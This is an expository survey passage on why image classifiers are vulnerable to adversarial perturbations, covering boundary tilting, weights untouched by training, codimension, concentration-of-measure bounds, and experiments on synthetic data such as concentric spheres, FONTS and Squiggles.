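Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin had proposed that the boundary between two classes extends beyond the surface on which the images lie and can tilt until it runs close to that surface. They attributed this tilt to overfitting. Relabelling counts against overfitting as the cause because, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, perturbations that arose only from overfitting would not teach a new network to classify clean images. But the boundary could still lie close to the surface for another reason. In the example with three numbers, it does so because the classifier relies on a real but very small difference between cats and dogs.

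## Mathematical arguments about the direction of adversarial perturbations

A classifier can also be fragile in directions in which the training images never vary. Ordinary training does not change the weights in those directions, so they keep their random initial values. An attacker can exploit these weights as easily as the trained ones.

For simple classifiers, it follows exactly from the way training works that adversarial perturbations point out of the region the data occupy. Rival theories are based on the assumption that images fill much of pixel space, and imply that most images lie close to a misclassified one even within the region the data occupy.

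### Weights that training never changes

Suppose that every training image lies in a flat subspace of pixel space, that the classifier is linear, and that training is plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights. The classifier computes a score w · x and answers according to its sign. Each training step changes the weights by

w ← w + η Σ cᵢ xᵢ

where η is the step size and cᵢ is a number that depends on the label of image xᵢ and on how badly the classifier does on it. Whatever those numbers are, the change is a weighted sum of training images, so it lies in the subspace. The part of w normal to the subspace never moves.

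For example, suppose one class lies at +1 and the other at −1 on a single axis, with every other coordinate at zero. Training has brought the weight on that axis to 1. It has not changed the weights on the other axes, which form a vector of length 3. The classifier gets every image right, because the unchanged weights only multiply zeros.

An image at +1 has a score of 1. The shortest perturbation that brings the score down to zero runs straight against w, and its length is the score divided by the length of w:

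‖δ‖ = 1 / √(1² + 3²) = 1/√10 ≈ 0.32

Nine-tenths of its squared length is normal to the data. An attacker restricted to the data axis would need a perturbation of length 1, while one restricted to normal directions would need a length of 1/3, barely more than with no restriction. The normal part of w is the same for every image, so one direction (reversed for the other class) works on all of them.

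Whether 90% is a lot depends on what share of a random vector's squared length would be normal to the data. With nine normal axes, that share would also be 90%. With 3071, it would be 99.97%, so this δ would be far more aligned with the data than noise is. The argument therefore doesn't imply a tangent share below d/D. The untouched weights are random and favour no normal direction, so if training has made the tangent weights larger than they were at the start, the tangent share will be above d/D even when most of the perturbation is normal.

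### Tilting the boundary

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, consider directions in which the data vary a little as well as those in which they don't vary at all. They too assume a linear classifier and two classes. They measure how far the classifier's boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of whichever class average is closer.

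If the data have no variance in some direction, tilting the boundary towards it by any angle below 90° changes no labels but brings the boundary closer to the images. In the example above, the weights 1 and 3 tilt the boundary by 71.6°, and the distance to it is cos 71.6° ≈ 0.32.

Tilting a classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data varies little barely changes how the data is classified. Tanay and Griffin take normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in the direction the classifier mainly uses and 10⁻⁶ in the tilting direction. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but it reduces the boundary's distance from the class averages by a factor of about six.

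To test whether training produces such tilts, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines (linear classifiers that maximize the gap between two classes) to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST. The boundary tilted about 4° from the nearest-centroid boundary under a strong penalty on large weights and about 83° under a weak one. Test error was lowest at intermediate penalties. Under the weakest penalties, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, the weights shifted towards low-variance directions, and the perturbations came to look like noise. Tanay and Griffin therefore attribute the tilt to overfitting.

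The support vector machine's weights never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance. This agrees with the algebra above, since a support vector machine has no random starting weights that could persist in those directions. Such directions are a weakness only when training starts from random weights.

Untouched weights would also not easily explain the relabelling experiment. In the example with weights 1 and 3, suppose the attacker moves each image as far beyond the boundary as it was in front of it. The image at +1 ends up at 0.8 on the data axis and 0.6 away from it, and is relabelled as the other class. A new linear classifier that starts with weights near zero and trains only on such images misclassifies every clean image, whereas the networks of Ilyas and colleagues classified 43.7% of clean images correctly. A curved boundary can behave differently, as Shamir, Melamed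 and BenShmuel (2021) argue in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions, which would leave the gradient pointing along the image manifold. Srinivas and colleagues later reached a similar view by splitting the gradient into its tangent and normal parts.

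### Networks with a hidden layer

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument about untouched weights to a network with one hidden layer of m units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (a ReLU). The network adds these outputs with fixed weights of +1/√m or −1/√m. They assume that the images lie exactly in a d-dimensional linear subspace, that gradient descent trains only the units' incoming weights, and that those weights start as random numbers with variance 1/D.

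Each update to a unit is again a weighted sum of training images, so its normal part stays where it started. If k of the m units are active for an image, then with high probability the normal part of the gradient there has a length of at least

√( k(D − d) / 2mD )

With half the units active and nearly all directions normal, this is about 0.5. A matching upper bound gives about 1.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee that a small perturbation will fool the network, because units switch on and off as the image moves. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a direction explicitly. They take the part of each unit's weight vector that is perpendicular to the subspace, add these parts for units with negative output weights, and subtract them for units with positive ones. Moving an image far enough in this direction turns any positive score negative, and moving it far enough the opposite way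 turns any negative score positive. Because the direction is perpendicular to the subspace, moving along it takes the image farther from every real image of either class.

The theorem is less useful for networks of realistic size. It requires

D − d ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D)

For CIFAR-10 images with d = 30, this condition allows at most 8 hidden units, although Melamed and colleagues attribute it to their method of proof. The upper limit on the perturbation's length is also large. If a quarter of the units are active and have the opposite sign to the score, the limit is 45 times the magnitude of the score, while an all-white CIFAR-10 image has a length of only 55. The theorem therefore shows how vulnerability grows with dimension, but not that any particular network is severely vulnerable.

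It does suggest two remedies that shrink the untouched weights. Training can start from smaller random weights, or it can use L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and multiplies the untouched ones by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the normal weights in the earlier example shrink from 3 to 0.3, the smallest fooling perturbation grows from 0.32 to 0.96 and its normal share falls from 90% to 8%.

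Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in the first layer of three-layer networks. They used MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions and, separately, random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space. Smaller weights made the networks harder to fool with attacks that could move in any direction and with attacks perpendicular to the data subspace. The smaller weights made almost no difference to attacks along the subspace, as the theory predicts.

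With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.0005, the untouched weights shrink tenfold in about 46,000 steps. Engineers commonly train image classifiers with this kind of penalty, and ordinary attacks still fool them, so untouched weights are probably not the main cause of adversarial examples in such networks.

### How well photographs fit the assumption

The theorem requires directions with no variance at all, which some simple image sets have. In the MNIST 3s and 7s that Tanay and Griffin used, about 145 of the 784 directions had no variance, as one would expect when pixels near the edge are always black. Photographs are unlikely to have any such directions, because camera noise alone produces some variation in every direction.

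Natural images vary much less in some directions than in others. Melamed and colleagues ranked the directions of CIFAR-10 by variance and found that the first 98 account for 90% of the total variance. The remaining 2,974 account for the other 10%, so on average each has about 1/270 as much variance as each of the first 98.

Training changes weights slowly in directions where the data vary little. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, each step multiplies what remains of the starting weight in a direction with variance v by (1 − ηv), where η is the learning rate. The largest variance limits how big η can be. If η is 1 divided by that variance, a direction with 10,000 times less variance still keeps 37% of its starting weight after 10,000 steps. Data that vary slightly outside a subspace can therefore behave much like data that lie exactly in it, at least until training has run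 for a long time.

Curvature is a bigger problem for the theory. For example, a black 32 × 32 pixel image with a single white dot can be described by two numbers, the dot's row and column, so the set of all such images has only two intrinsic dimensions. But every pixel is white in some image, so a flat subspace that contains the whole set needs all 1024 dimensions, which leaves no direction perpendicular to it. Objects in natural images can also appear anywhere in the frame, so natural images may not lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace even if their intrinsic dimension is low. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

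### Codimension

Codimension is the ambient dimension minus the intrinsic dimension, D − d, which is the number of normal directions at each point. It is also defined for curved surfaces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), call high codimension a key source of adversarial examples. A classifier can label every point of the manifold correctly and still misclassify many points just off it, and each extra normal direction gives an attacker another way to leave the manifold.

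The same geometry is a difficulty for adversarial training, which tries to make the classifier correct throughout a small ball around each training image. Suppose the balls have radius ε, the same as the attacker's limit, and consider a new image on a flat part of the manifold at a distance of ε/2 from the nearest training image. By Pythagoras, the ball around that training image extends only

√(ε² − ε²/4) ≈ 0.87ε

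in the normal directions above the new image, whereas the attacker can move by ε. With one normal direction, the ball covers 87% of the attacker's range. With c normal directions it covers 0.87 to the power c of the volume, which is 24% for c = 10, less than a millionth for c = 100 and about 10⁻¹⁹⁰ for the 3042 normal directions of the CIFAR-10 example.

That last figure overstates the problem. A ball only 12% larger would cover the whole range, and a classifier can still be right outside the balls on which it trained. But training images are usually much farther apart than ε, and collecting more of them is an impractical way to close the gaps, because halving the distance between neighbours on a 30-dimensional surface takes about a billion times as many images.

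*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) proposes replacing the fixed-size balls around training images with Voronoi cells. An image's Voronoi cell contains all the points closer to it than to any other training image. Unlike the balls, these cells fit together without gaps, however many normal directions there are.

High codimension alone isn't enough to make a classifier fragile. Consider a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest training image. If the data lie in a flat subspace and n is a normal perturbation, then

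‖x + n − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖n‖²

The perturbation adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training image, so the nearest training image, and therefore the label, stays the same. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* also finds that some classification algorithms are less sensitive to codimension than others.

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) ties vulnerability to the same difference between D and d, again in a network with one hidden layer. In the model with untouched weights, the gap's effect depends on the scale of the initial weights. At the usual variance of 1/D, a unit's weights in the normal directions have a length of about √((D − d)/D). For d = 30, this is 0.71 when D is 60 and 0.995 when D is 3072, and it never exceeds 1. Once D is much larger than d, increasing D further hardly changes the length of the perturbation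 that fools the network, but it makes the perturbation fainter because the same length is spread over more pixels.

### Splitting the risk into normal and tangent parts

If most perturbations are nearly normal, protecting a classifier against normal attacks and tangent attacks separately might be enough. In *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They assume that images from two classes lie exactly on a smooth surface, that the classifier's score is continuous, and that its boundary has no thickness. The attack limit ε must also be small enough that every point within ε of the surface has a single closest point on it. How small depends on how sharply the surface bends and how close its folds come to each other.

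The adversarial risk R(ε) is the share of images that some perturbation of size up to ε can get misclassified. The normal risk allows only perturbations normal to the surface, and the in-manifold risk only moves to other points on the surface. Zhang and colleagues prove that

R(ε) ≤ ordinary error + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby normal risk(ε)

To see where the terms come from, take an image x that the classifier gets right and an adversarial image x′ at most ε away. Let p be the point of the surface closest to x′. Since p is no farther from x′ than x is, p lies within 2ε of x. If the classifier is wrong at p, x counts towards the in-manifold risk. If the classifier is right at p, going from p to x′ is a successful normal attack on p. When p differs from x, x may be safe from normal attacks, and the last term covers this case.

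Their counterexample shows that the last term can't be dropped. The data all belong to one class and fill a line segment of length 1 in a plane. The boundary runs at a distance of 1 above and below the line, except at n narrow notches, with a combined width of 1/n, where it comes within ε/2 of the line. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, an attack normal to the line works on only 1% of the data, and no attack along the line works. But an unrestricted attacker can fool the classifier on every point by moving sideways by at most 0.005 and then up by just over 0.05. These perturbations are at least 99% normal by squared length, but most fail without the small sideways step.

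If the normal risk is exactly zero, however, the last term disappears and only the ordinary error and the in-manifold risk remain. This guarantee is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows how sharply their manifold bends, and hence whether a given ε is small enough. The in-manifold risk also compares the classifier's answer at the new point with the original image's label, so even a perfect classifier has some in-manifold risk if a 3 can turn into an 8 within a distance of 2ε.

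### Errors close to every image

Everything so far relies on images having little or no variation in most directions. A different set of results uses the opposite assumption, that each class is spread over a high-dimensional region, and relies on a property called concentration of measure. Take any set that fills at least half of the unit cube [0, 1]ᴰ. The share of the cube farther than ε from that set is at most

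e^(−πε²)

This is 4.3% for ε = 1 and less than 0.001% for ε = 2, in any number of dimensions. Two random points in a 3072-dimensional cube are typically about 23 apart, so by comparison nearly every point in it is close to every large set.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, set out what follows for classifiers. According to a theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, if a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class, then an image of that class is either already misclassified or within ε of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

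1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10, and at least 93% of images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another answer. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is a typical change of fewer than five brightness steps.

This holds even for a perfect classifier, because the true classes in this setting also come this close to one another. A perturbation that crosses between them changes the true label, so the result is not an adversarial example. Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at the region where a classifier is wrong. By the same inequality, if the errors fill 1% of the cube, at least 95% of the cube lies within about 2.2 of an error. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) derived a similar link between error rate and distance to the nearest error for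 points on concentric spheres in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*.

None of these results depends on a direction normal to the manifold. If the data fill the cube, d equals D and every perturbation within the cube stays on the manifold. Fawzi and colleagues extended the argument to a manifold by assuming a smooth generator whose latent codes follow a Gaussian distribution. If a classifier assigns one label to half of the codes, 97.7% of all codes lie within a distance of 2 of that half, whatever the dimension of the latent space. The image generated from a nearby code is in the generator's range, although its true label may have changed here too.

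### Why real images may escape these results

Pal and colleagues replied that a robust classifier can exist if each class is confined to a small enough region. They call a class localised if nearly all of it fits into a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier requires at least one localised class. Localisation alone doesn't guarantee robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

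At the extreme, a true manifold with d < D has no volume, so U is infinite and the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. The manifold hypothesis and the bounded-density assumption therefore can't both hold exactly.

To find out which is closer to the truth, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume of image classes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and AI-generated images labelled by generator. For each class, they found the smallest box that contains all its images and has sides along the principal directions of variation. For the seeds, the geometric mean of the side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and only 0.05 at 96 × 96. The box for 32 × 32 images has 3072 sides, and its volume is the product of their lengths, so it takes up less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the cube.

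With a volume this small, the theorem becomes informative for 32 × 32 images only when ε reaches about 28. A perturbation that large is far bigger than real adversarial perturbations and could turn a picture made entirely of black and white pixels into uniform grey.

The volume estimates are uncertain. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the team made dozens of altered copies of each photograph, and the box may fit these copies more tightly than it would fit new photographs. Correcting for this probably wouldn't make the theorem apply at the perturbation sizes they observed, because the box's sides would need a geometric mean above 0.999, and photographs don't vary nearly that much in most directions.

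### Larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then attacked 192 networks, spanning four architectures with and without defences, on the same images at four sizes. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, this change was about 6 to more than 20 times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. They conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the input dimension rises, even though the classes are strongly localised.

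The conclusion depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. The larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, so if the L2 length stayed constant, the average squared change per value would be 1/39 as large. Converting the published figures to L2 lengths gives a different trend.

| Image set | Squared change per value, 64 × 64 | Squared change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
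| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

For these networks, the perturbations became fainter but longer. The trend isn't the same for every network. On the AI-generated images, the perturbation for an undefended ResNet-50 had to be 0.29 long at the smaller size but only 0.16 at the larger one.

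Enlarging a small perturbation along with the picture keeps the change per pixel constant. Tanay and Griffin found roughly this pattern with linear classifiers when they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels. The perturbation length needed to fool the classifiers rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width of the image. The networks in the 2026 experiments were fooled by smaller changes per pixel as the images grew, so their attackers must have gained something from the additional fine detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

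### Many directions at once

*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) offers a framework that could cover both kinds of theory. It gives each point on the data manifold an escape energy, the size of the smallest perturbation that takes it to the classifier's boundary by a permitted path, and then studies how much of the data can escape as the energy limit rises. In the example with weights 1 and 3, every image can escape at a limit of 0.5 if all paths are permitted, but none can if paths must stay on the data axis. Huang treats whether a particular attack can find an escape path as a separate question. The framework doesn't predict which way perturbations point, because that depends on the data and the classifier.

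Measurements of real decision boundaries also show the limits of the linear theory. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on. On an ordinarily trained network, the distance to the boundary grew only slowly, and the perturbations stayed hard to see for the first 50 directions. On a linear classifier with ten classes, the same search would find at most nine directions, because moving at right angles to those nine leaves the differences between class scores unchanged. The boundaries of real networks must therefore curve around the image.

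Paiton and colleagues didn't split these 50 perpendicular directions into tangent and normal parts, but the directions can't all fit into a tangent space with fewer than 50 dimensions. If the tangent space has d dimensions, their tangent shares add up to at most d. If CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of 34, the highest of the estimates given earlier, the average tangent share is at most 34/50, or 68%, and the average normal share is at least 32%. If the true dimension is above 50, as the larger estimates for MNIST make conceivable, this argument sets no limit.

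## Experiments in which the manifold is known

Nobody knows the dimension of the CIFAR-10 manifold, so it is hard to say how much of a perturbation points off it. Researchers can avoid this problem by making their own data. If a program draws every image from a few settings, such as the position and angle of a letter, those settings act as coordinates on the manifold. Researchers can then measure how far an adversarial image is from the manifold by searching for the closest image the program can draw. They can also work out the correct label, because they know what the program drew.

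### Two concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues used points instead of pictures. Each point is a vector of 500 numbers whose length is either 1 or 1.3, and it is labeled by that length. The manifold is therefore two 499-dimensional spheres. A point's distance from the manifold is the difference between its length and 1 or 1.3, whichever is closer.

They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1000 units on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no errors. They then attacked it with up to 1000 steps of PGD, but after each step they rescaled the altered point x̂ to the length of the original:

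x̂ ← ‖x‖ · x̂ / ‖x̂‖

The attack returns each point to the sphere it came from, so the true label, which depends only on length, cannot change. Errors were too rare to turn up in 20 million random tests, but the attack found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A simpler network shows how this can happen. It decides between the spheres by checking whether

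α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

is greater than 1, where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 of the 500 α's were outside that range, but the network again made no errors on 20 million test points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so α's that are too high and too low average out. An attacker can undo the averaging. If α₁ is 1.2, moving a point of the inner sphere towards the first axis raises the sum to as much as 1.2, and the network places the point on the outer sphere. When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on unlimited data, all the α's came out right and it had no adversarial examples.

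They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of coordinates and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into standard deviations. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about 1.7 in a million, some 6000 times lower. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance was close to this limit.

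With fewer than 100 coordinates, the attack found no errors, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a failed attack doesn't prove there are none.

### Letters with known transformations

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, describe FONTS, a data set that looks more like images. They drew each letter from A to J in each of 1000 fonts 112 times, with random shifts, shears, sizes and rotations, which gave 1.12 million images of 28 × 28 pixels. A function called the decoder produces each image from the letter, the font and six numbers that describe the transformation (two for the shift, two for the shear, and one each for size and rotation).

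They projected ordinary adversarial examples back onto the manifold. For each adversarial image x̃, the computer adjusted the settings z to find the closest image that the decoder could draw:

z̃ = argmin ‖x̃ − dec(z)‖²

The result was usually very close to the original image, so the distance from x̃ to the manifold was about ‖δ‖, the largest possible for that perturbation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, often at nearly a right angle.

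The adversarial images clearly leave the manifold, but the experiment doesn't show that attacks avoid it more than random noise does, even though the perturbations are at a right angle to it. With six smooth settings and 784 pixels, random noise would have only 6/784, or 0.8%, of its squared length along the manifold, so it would also end up about ‖δ‖ away. Even if a tenth of a perturbation's squared length ran along the manifold, 13 times the share expected by chance, the distance would still be 95% of ‖δ‖.

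Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the right angle. A well-trained network's loss (its error on the true label) is close to zero for all images on the manifold. If the loss were exactly constant there, its gradient would have no component along the manifold, so an attack that followed the gradient would leave the manifold at a right angle.

In practice the loss is only nearly constant, and its gradient on the manifold is small in every direction. The argument needs the gradient's tangent part to be small compared with its normal part, and a low loss alone doesn't guarantee that. The argument also fails near any on-manifold adversarial example, because the loss has to rise on the way to it.

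The researchers ran a similar check on the digits in EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. They had no true decoder for this dataset, so they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. Ordinary adversarial examples were clearly farther from this space than test images or on-manifold adversarial examples. As in the earlier check, these distances should be compared with that of random noise. A 50-dimensional space contains 6.4% of the squared length of random noise, so the noise's distance from the space is 97% of its length. The check requires both the clean image and the altered one, so it cannot be used to detect adversarial examples.

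### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

To find on-manifold adversarial examples, Stutz and colleagues moved the attack from the pixels to the settings. Starting from the settings z of a correctly classified image, they looked for a small change ζ that raises the classifier's loss:

maximise L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ) subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

where f is the classifier, y the true label and η the size limit. Whatever ζ is, the decoder draws an image that belongs to the manifold. On FONTS, the attack slightly rotates, shifts or stretches the letter.

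A change along the manifold can also alter the true label, so Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example x̃ by two conditions:

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′

Here p(y | x̃) is the probability, under the process that generates the data, that an image like x̃ has the label y. The classifier has to misclassify x̃ while the original label is still the most likely.

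Nobody can compute this probability for handwritten digits or photographs. On FONTS, the attack keeps the letter fixed and treats its label as correct under every transformation. This is usually reasonable, but the rotations go up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an H on its side looks much like an I with serifs, which is also in the set. The classifier could then be marked wrong for choosing the letter that the picture most probably shows.

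For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) and CelebA (photographs of faces, sorted into male and female), Stutz and colleagues trained a separate VAE-GAN on each class. A VAE-GAN combines the encoder and decoder of a VAE with the second network of a GAN, which trains the decoder to produce realistic images. A decoder trained only on 3s should produce only 3s, so the label should stay correct as long as the decoder has learned its class well. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, the decoded images looked visibly different from real ones. Stutz and colleagues also tried a single VAE-GAN for all classes and report that their findings held, but that version lacks this safeguard, so an image could change from a 3 to an 8.

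### On-manifold examples as ordinary errors

An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that could have appeared in the test set with a correct label, but the network misclassifies it. Stutz and colleagues therefore regard these examples as generalisation errors, which are mistakes on new data of the kind the network was trained on.

Much of this follows from the definition, but experiments were needed to test whether networks with fewer test errors are also harder to attack on the manifold. They were, for several attacks and for both convolutional and plain multi-layer networks. With L2 attacks of limited size, the success rate rose roughly in proportion to the test error on FONTS and EMNIST, and on EMNIST the success rate was only a few per cent. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on roughly 50–70% of images. It penalises the size of the change instead of capping it, which probably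 let it search farther along the manifold.

By contrast, the success rate of ordinary attacks was about the same whether a network's test error was high or low, except after ordinary adversarial training. For the multi-layer networks, it was close to 100% almost regardless of accuracy. A network can thus classify images on the manifold much more accurately without becoming any more reliable on images just off it.

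Adversarial training on the manifold fits the same pattern. During training, the attacker changes the settings and the network learns from the resulting images. This improved accuracy on clean images, as more varied training data would, but did little against ordinary attacks. Stutz and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict, because each concerns a different set of images, but their experiments don't show how to get both at once.

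### Curves that may or may not cross

By design, the spheres and FONTS have no place on the manifold where one class turns into another. Kindermans and Staats criticise this in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, because a handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable from a 7. The two classes do meet in their Squiggles images. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve and is labelled by whether the curve crosses itself.

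In the version they studied most, a formula with 1200 random numbers gives 100 points along a curve. The program draws the image from these points. To find the label, it joins the points with straight lines and checks whether any two lines cross. So if an attacker changes the 1200 numbers, the program can compute the new true label. If the curve now crosses itself and the network classifies it that way, the network is correct.

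Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34 on 66 million such images, none of them shown twice. It classified 98.75% of the test images correctly.

| Attack | Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ordinary | 98.75% |
| Changes to the curve's settings, most effective size | Ordinary | 94.8% |
| Changes to pixels, L2 size 0.15 | Ordinary | 12.86% |
| Changes to pixels, L2 size 0.15 | With random noise added to the pixels | 92.84% |

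The limits on the two kinds of attack have different units, so setting them equal wouldn't make the attacks comparable. But the accuracy given for changes to the settings is the lowest over nine sizes, the largest 256 times the smallest. Bigger changes didn't help the attacker, because they more often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. Keeping the attack on the manifold reduced the error rate from 87% to about 5%, compared with 1.25% without any attack.

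In the noise experiment, Kindermans and Staats trained the network on images with random noise added. The noise had an average length of about 4.8, far more than the attack's 0.15, so the network learned the right answer in a thick layer around the manifold. Pixel attacks then caused errors on 7.16% of images instead of 87.14%, a reduction of 92%. Kindermans and Staats say that leaving the manifold explains that share of the successful attacks. The estimate is indirect, because they did not sort individual images into those on and off the manifold, and noise could also help by making the network smoother everywhere.

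The remaining errors tended to be closer than typical images to the true boundary between the classes. Kindermans and Staats estimated each image's distance from this boundary by changing its settings until the true label switched. Only 6% of ordinary test images were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of the test images that the network misclassified. Errors from attacks on the settings were also closer to the boundary than typical images, though not as close as the ordinary mistakes. By contrast, pixel attacks on the network trained without noise worked at almost any distance from the boundary, including on curves with large, obvious loops.

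### Why the spheres give a different answer

On the spheres, the network had on-manifold errors close to typical points despite an almost perfect test score. On Squiggles, a much less accurate network had few errors that an on-manifold attack could reach. The manifold's dimension probably explains most of the difference.

| Data | Ambient dimension D | Intrinsic dimension d | d/D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
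| Spheres | 500 | 499 | 99.8% |
| FONTS | 784 | 6 for each letter and font | 0.8% |
| Squiggles | 3,600 | at most 200 | at most 5.6% |

The figure for Squiggles is at most 200 because the image depends only on 100 points with two coordinates each.

Suppose a network's errors fill a cube-shaped region covering 0.1% of all possible combinations of settings, and an attacker can change every setting by up to 5% of its range. With six settings, the region spans 32% of each setting's range, and the attacker can reach it from only about 0.5% of images. With 499 settings, the region must span 98.6% of each range to cover the same 0.1%, and the attacker can reach it from any image.

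Where an attack ends up also depends on the number of directions normal to the manifold. A sphere has only one, so nearly all the directions open to an attacker lie along the manifold. The sphere experiments prove that on-manifold errors can exist near almost every point. FONTS has 778 normal directions at each point, and an unconstrained search there usually leaves the manifold, as the theories based on codimension predict.

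The amount of training data also affects robustness. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks to separate two boxes of random points that were far apart. Even when a network classified more than 99% of new points correctly, they could usually find a point inside the boxes that it misclassified. They report successful attacks with data of as few as five dimensions. The networks could become robust with enough data, but going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the amount needed almost 100-fold. With 500 dimensions, 10 million points weren't enough.

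Their search, which uses no gradients, found errors in low dimensions where PGD does not. The lack of errors below 100 dimensions on the spheres may therefore be partly due to a weak attack. In 100 dimensions, they also added 20,000 of the errors they had found to 100,000 training points, and the new network was just as easy to fool. Stutz and colleagues got better accuracy by attacking the network throughout training, on a manifold with far fewer dimensions.

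### From drawn images to photographs

Part of the evidence from letters and digits depends on their plain backgrounds. In EMNIST, pixels near the edge are almost always black. An attack that changes one of them produces an image unlike any real digit, so the image leaves the manifold whatever the effect on the classifier. In the MNIST digits used by Tanay and Griffin, there are about 145 directions in which the images don't vary. A perturbation δ spread evenly over all directions would have 18% of its squared length in those directions, which would put the image at least 0.43‖δ‖ from the manifold.

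FONTS and Squiggles have the same weakness. An attack can leave the manifold just by changing pixels that are constant among similar images. In Squiggles, pixels more than about 10 pixel widths from the curve are exactly zero, yet the attacks on the network trained without noise spread a checkerboard pattern over much of the image. A stricter test would let the attacker change only pixels that vary among similar images. Photographs have few constant pixels, so an attack has to leave their manifold by breaking the relations between pixels.

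The close link between error rate and distance on the spheres doesn't hold for real digits either. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical errors for MNIST that covered 1% of the images but was 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. By their estimate, an adversarially trained network had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. On MNIST, a network can therefore become more robust without becoming more accurate. The sphere theorem rules this out for networks already at its limit.

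Training with noise is also likely to help less with photographs. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their images and the length of the adversarial perturbation, which keeps the change per pixel the same. The accuracy of the network trained with noise fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. They note that similar training gave much weaker protection on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their own network needed about 55 times as many images as ImageNet has.

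Madan and colleagues used images closer to photographs. They rendered about half a million images of 3D models from 11 categories, choosing the camera and lights at random from known ranges. The camera has 10 settings and each of up to four lights has 11, so a scene has between 21 and 54 settings. They then searched for small changes to the camera or lighting that made a network misclassify an object it had recognised.

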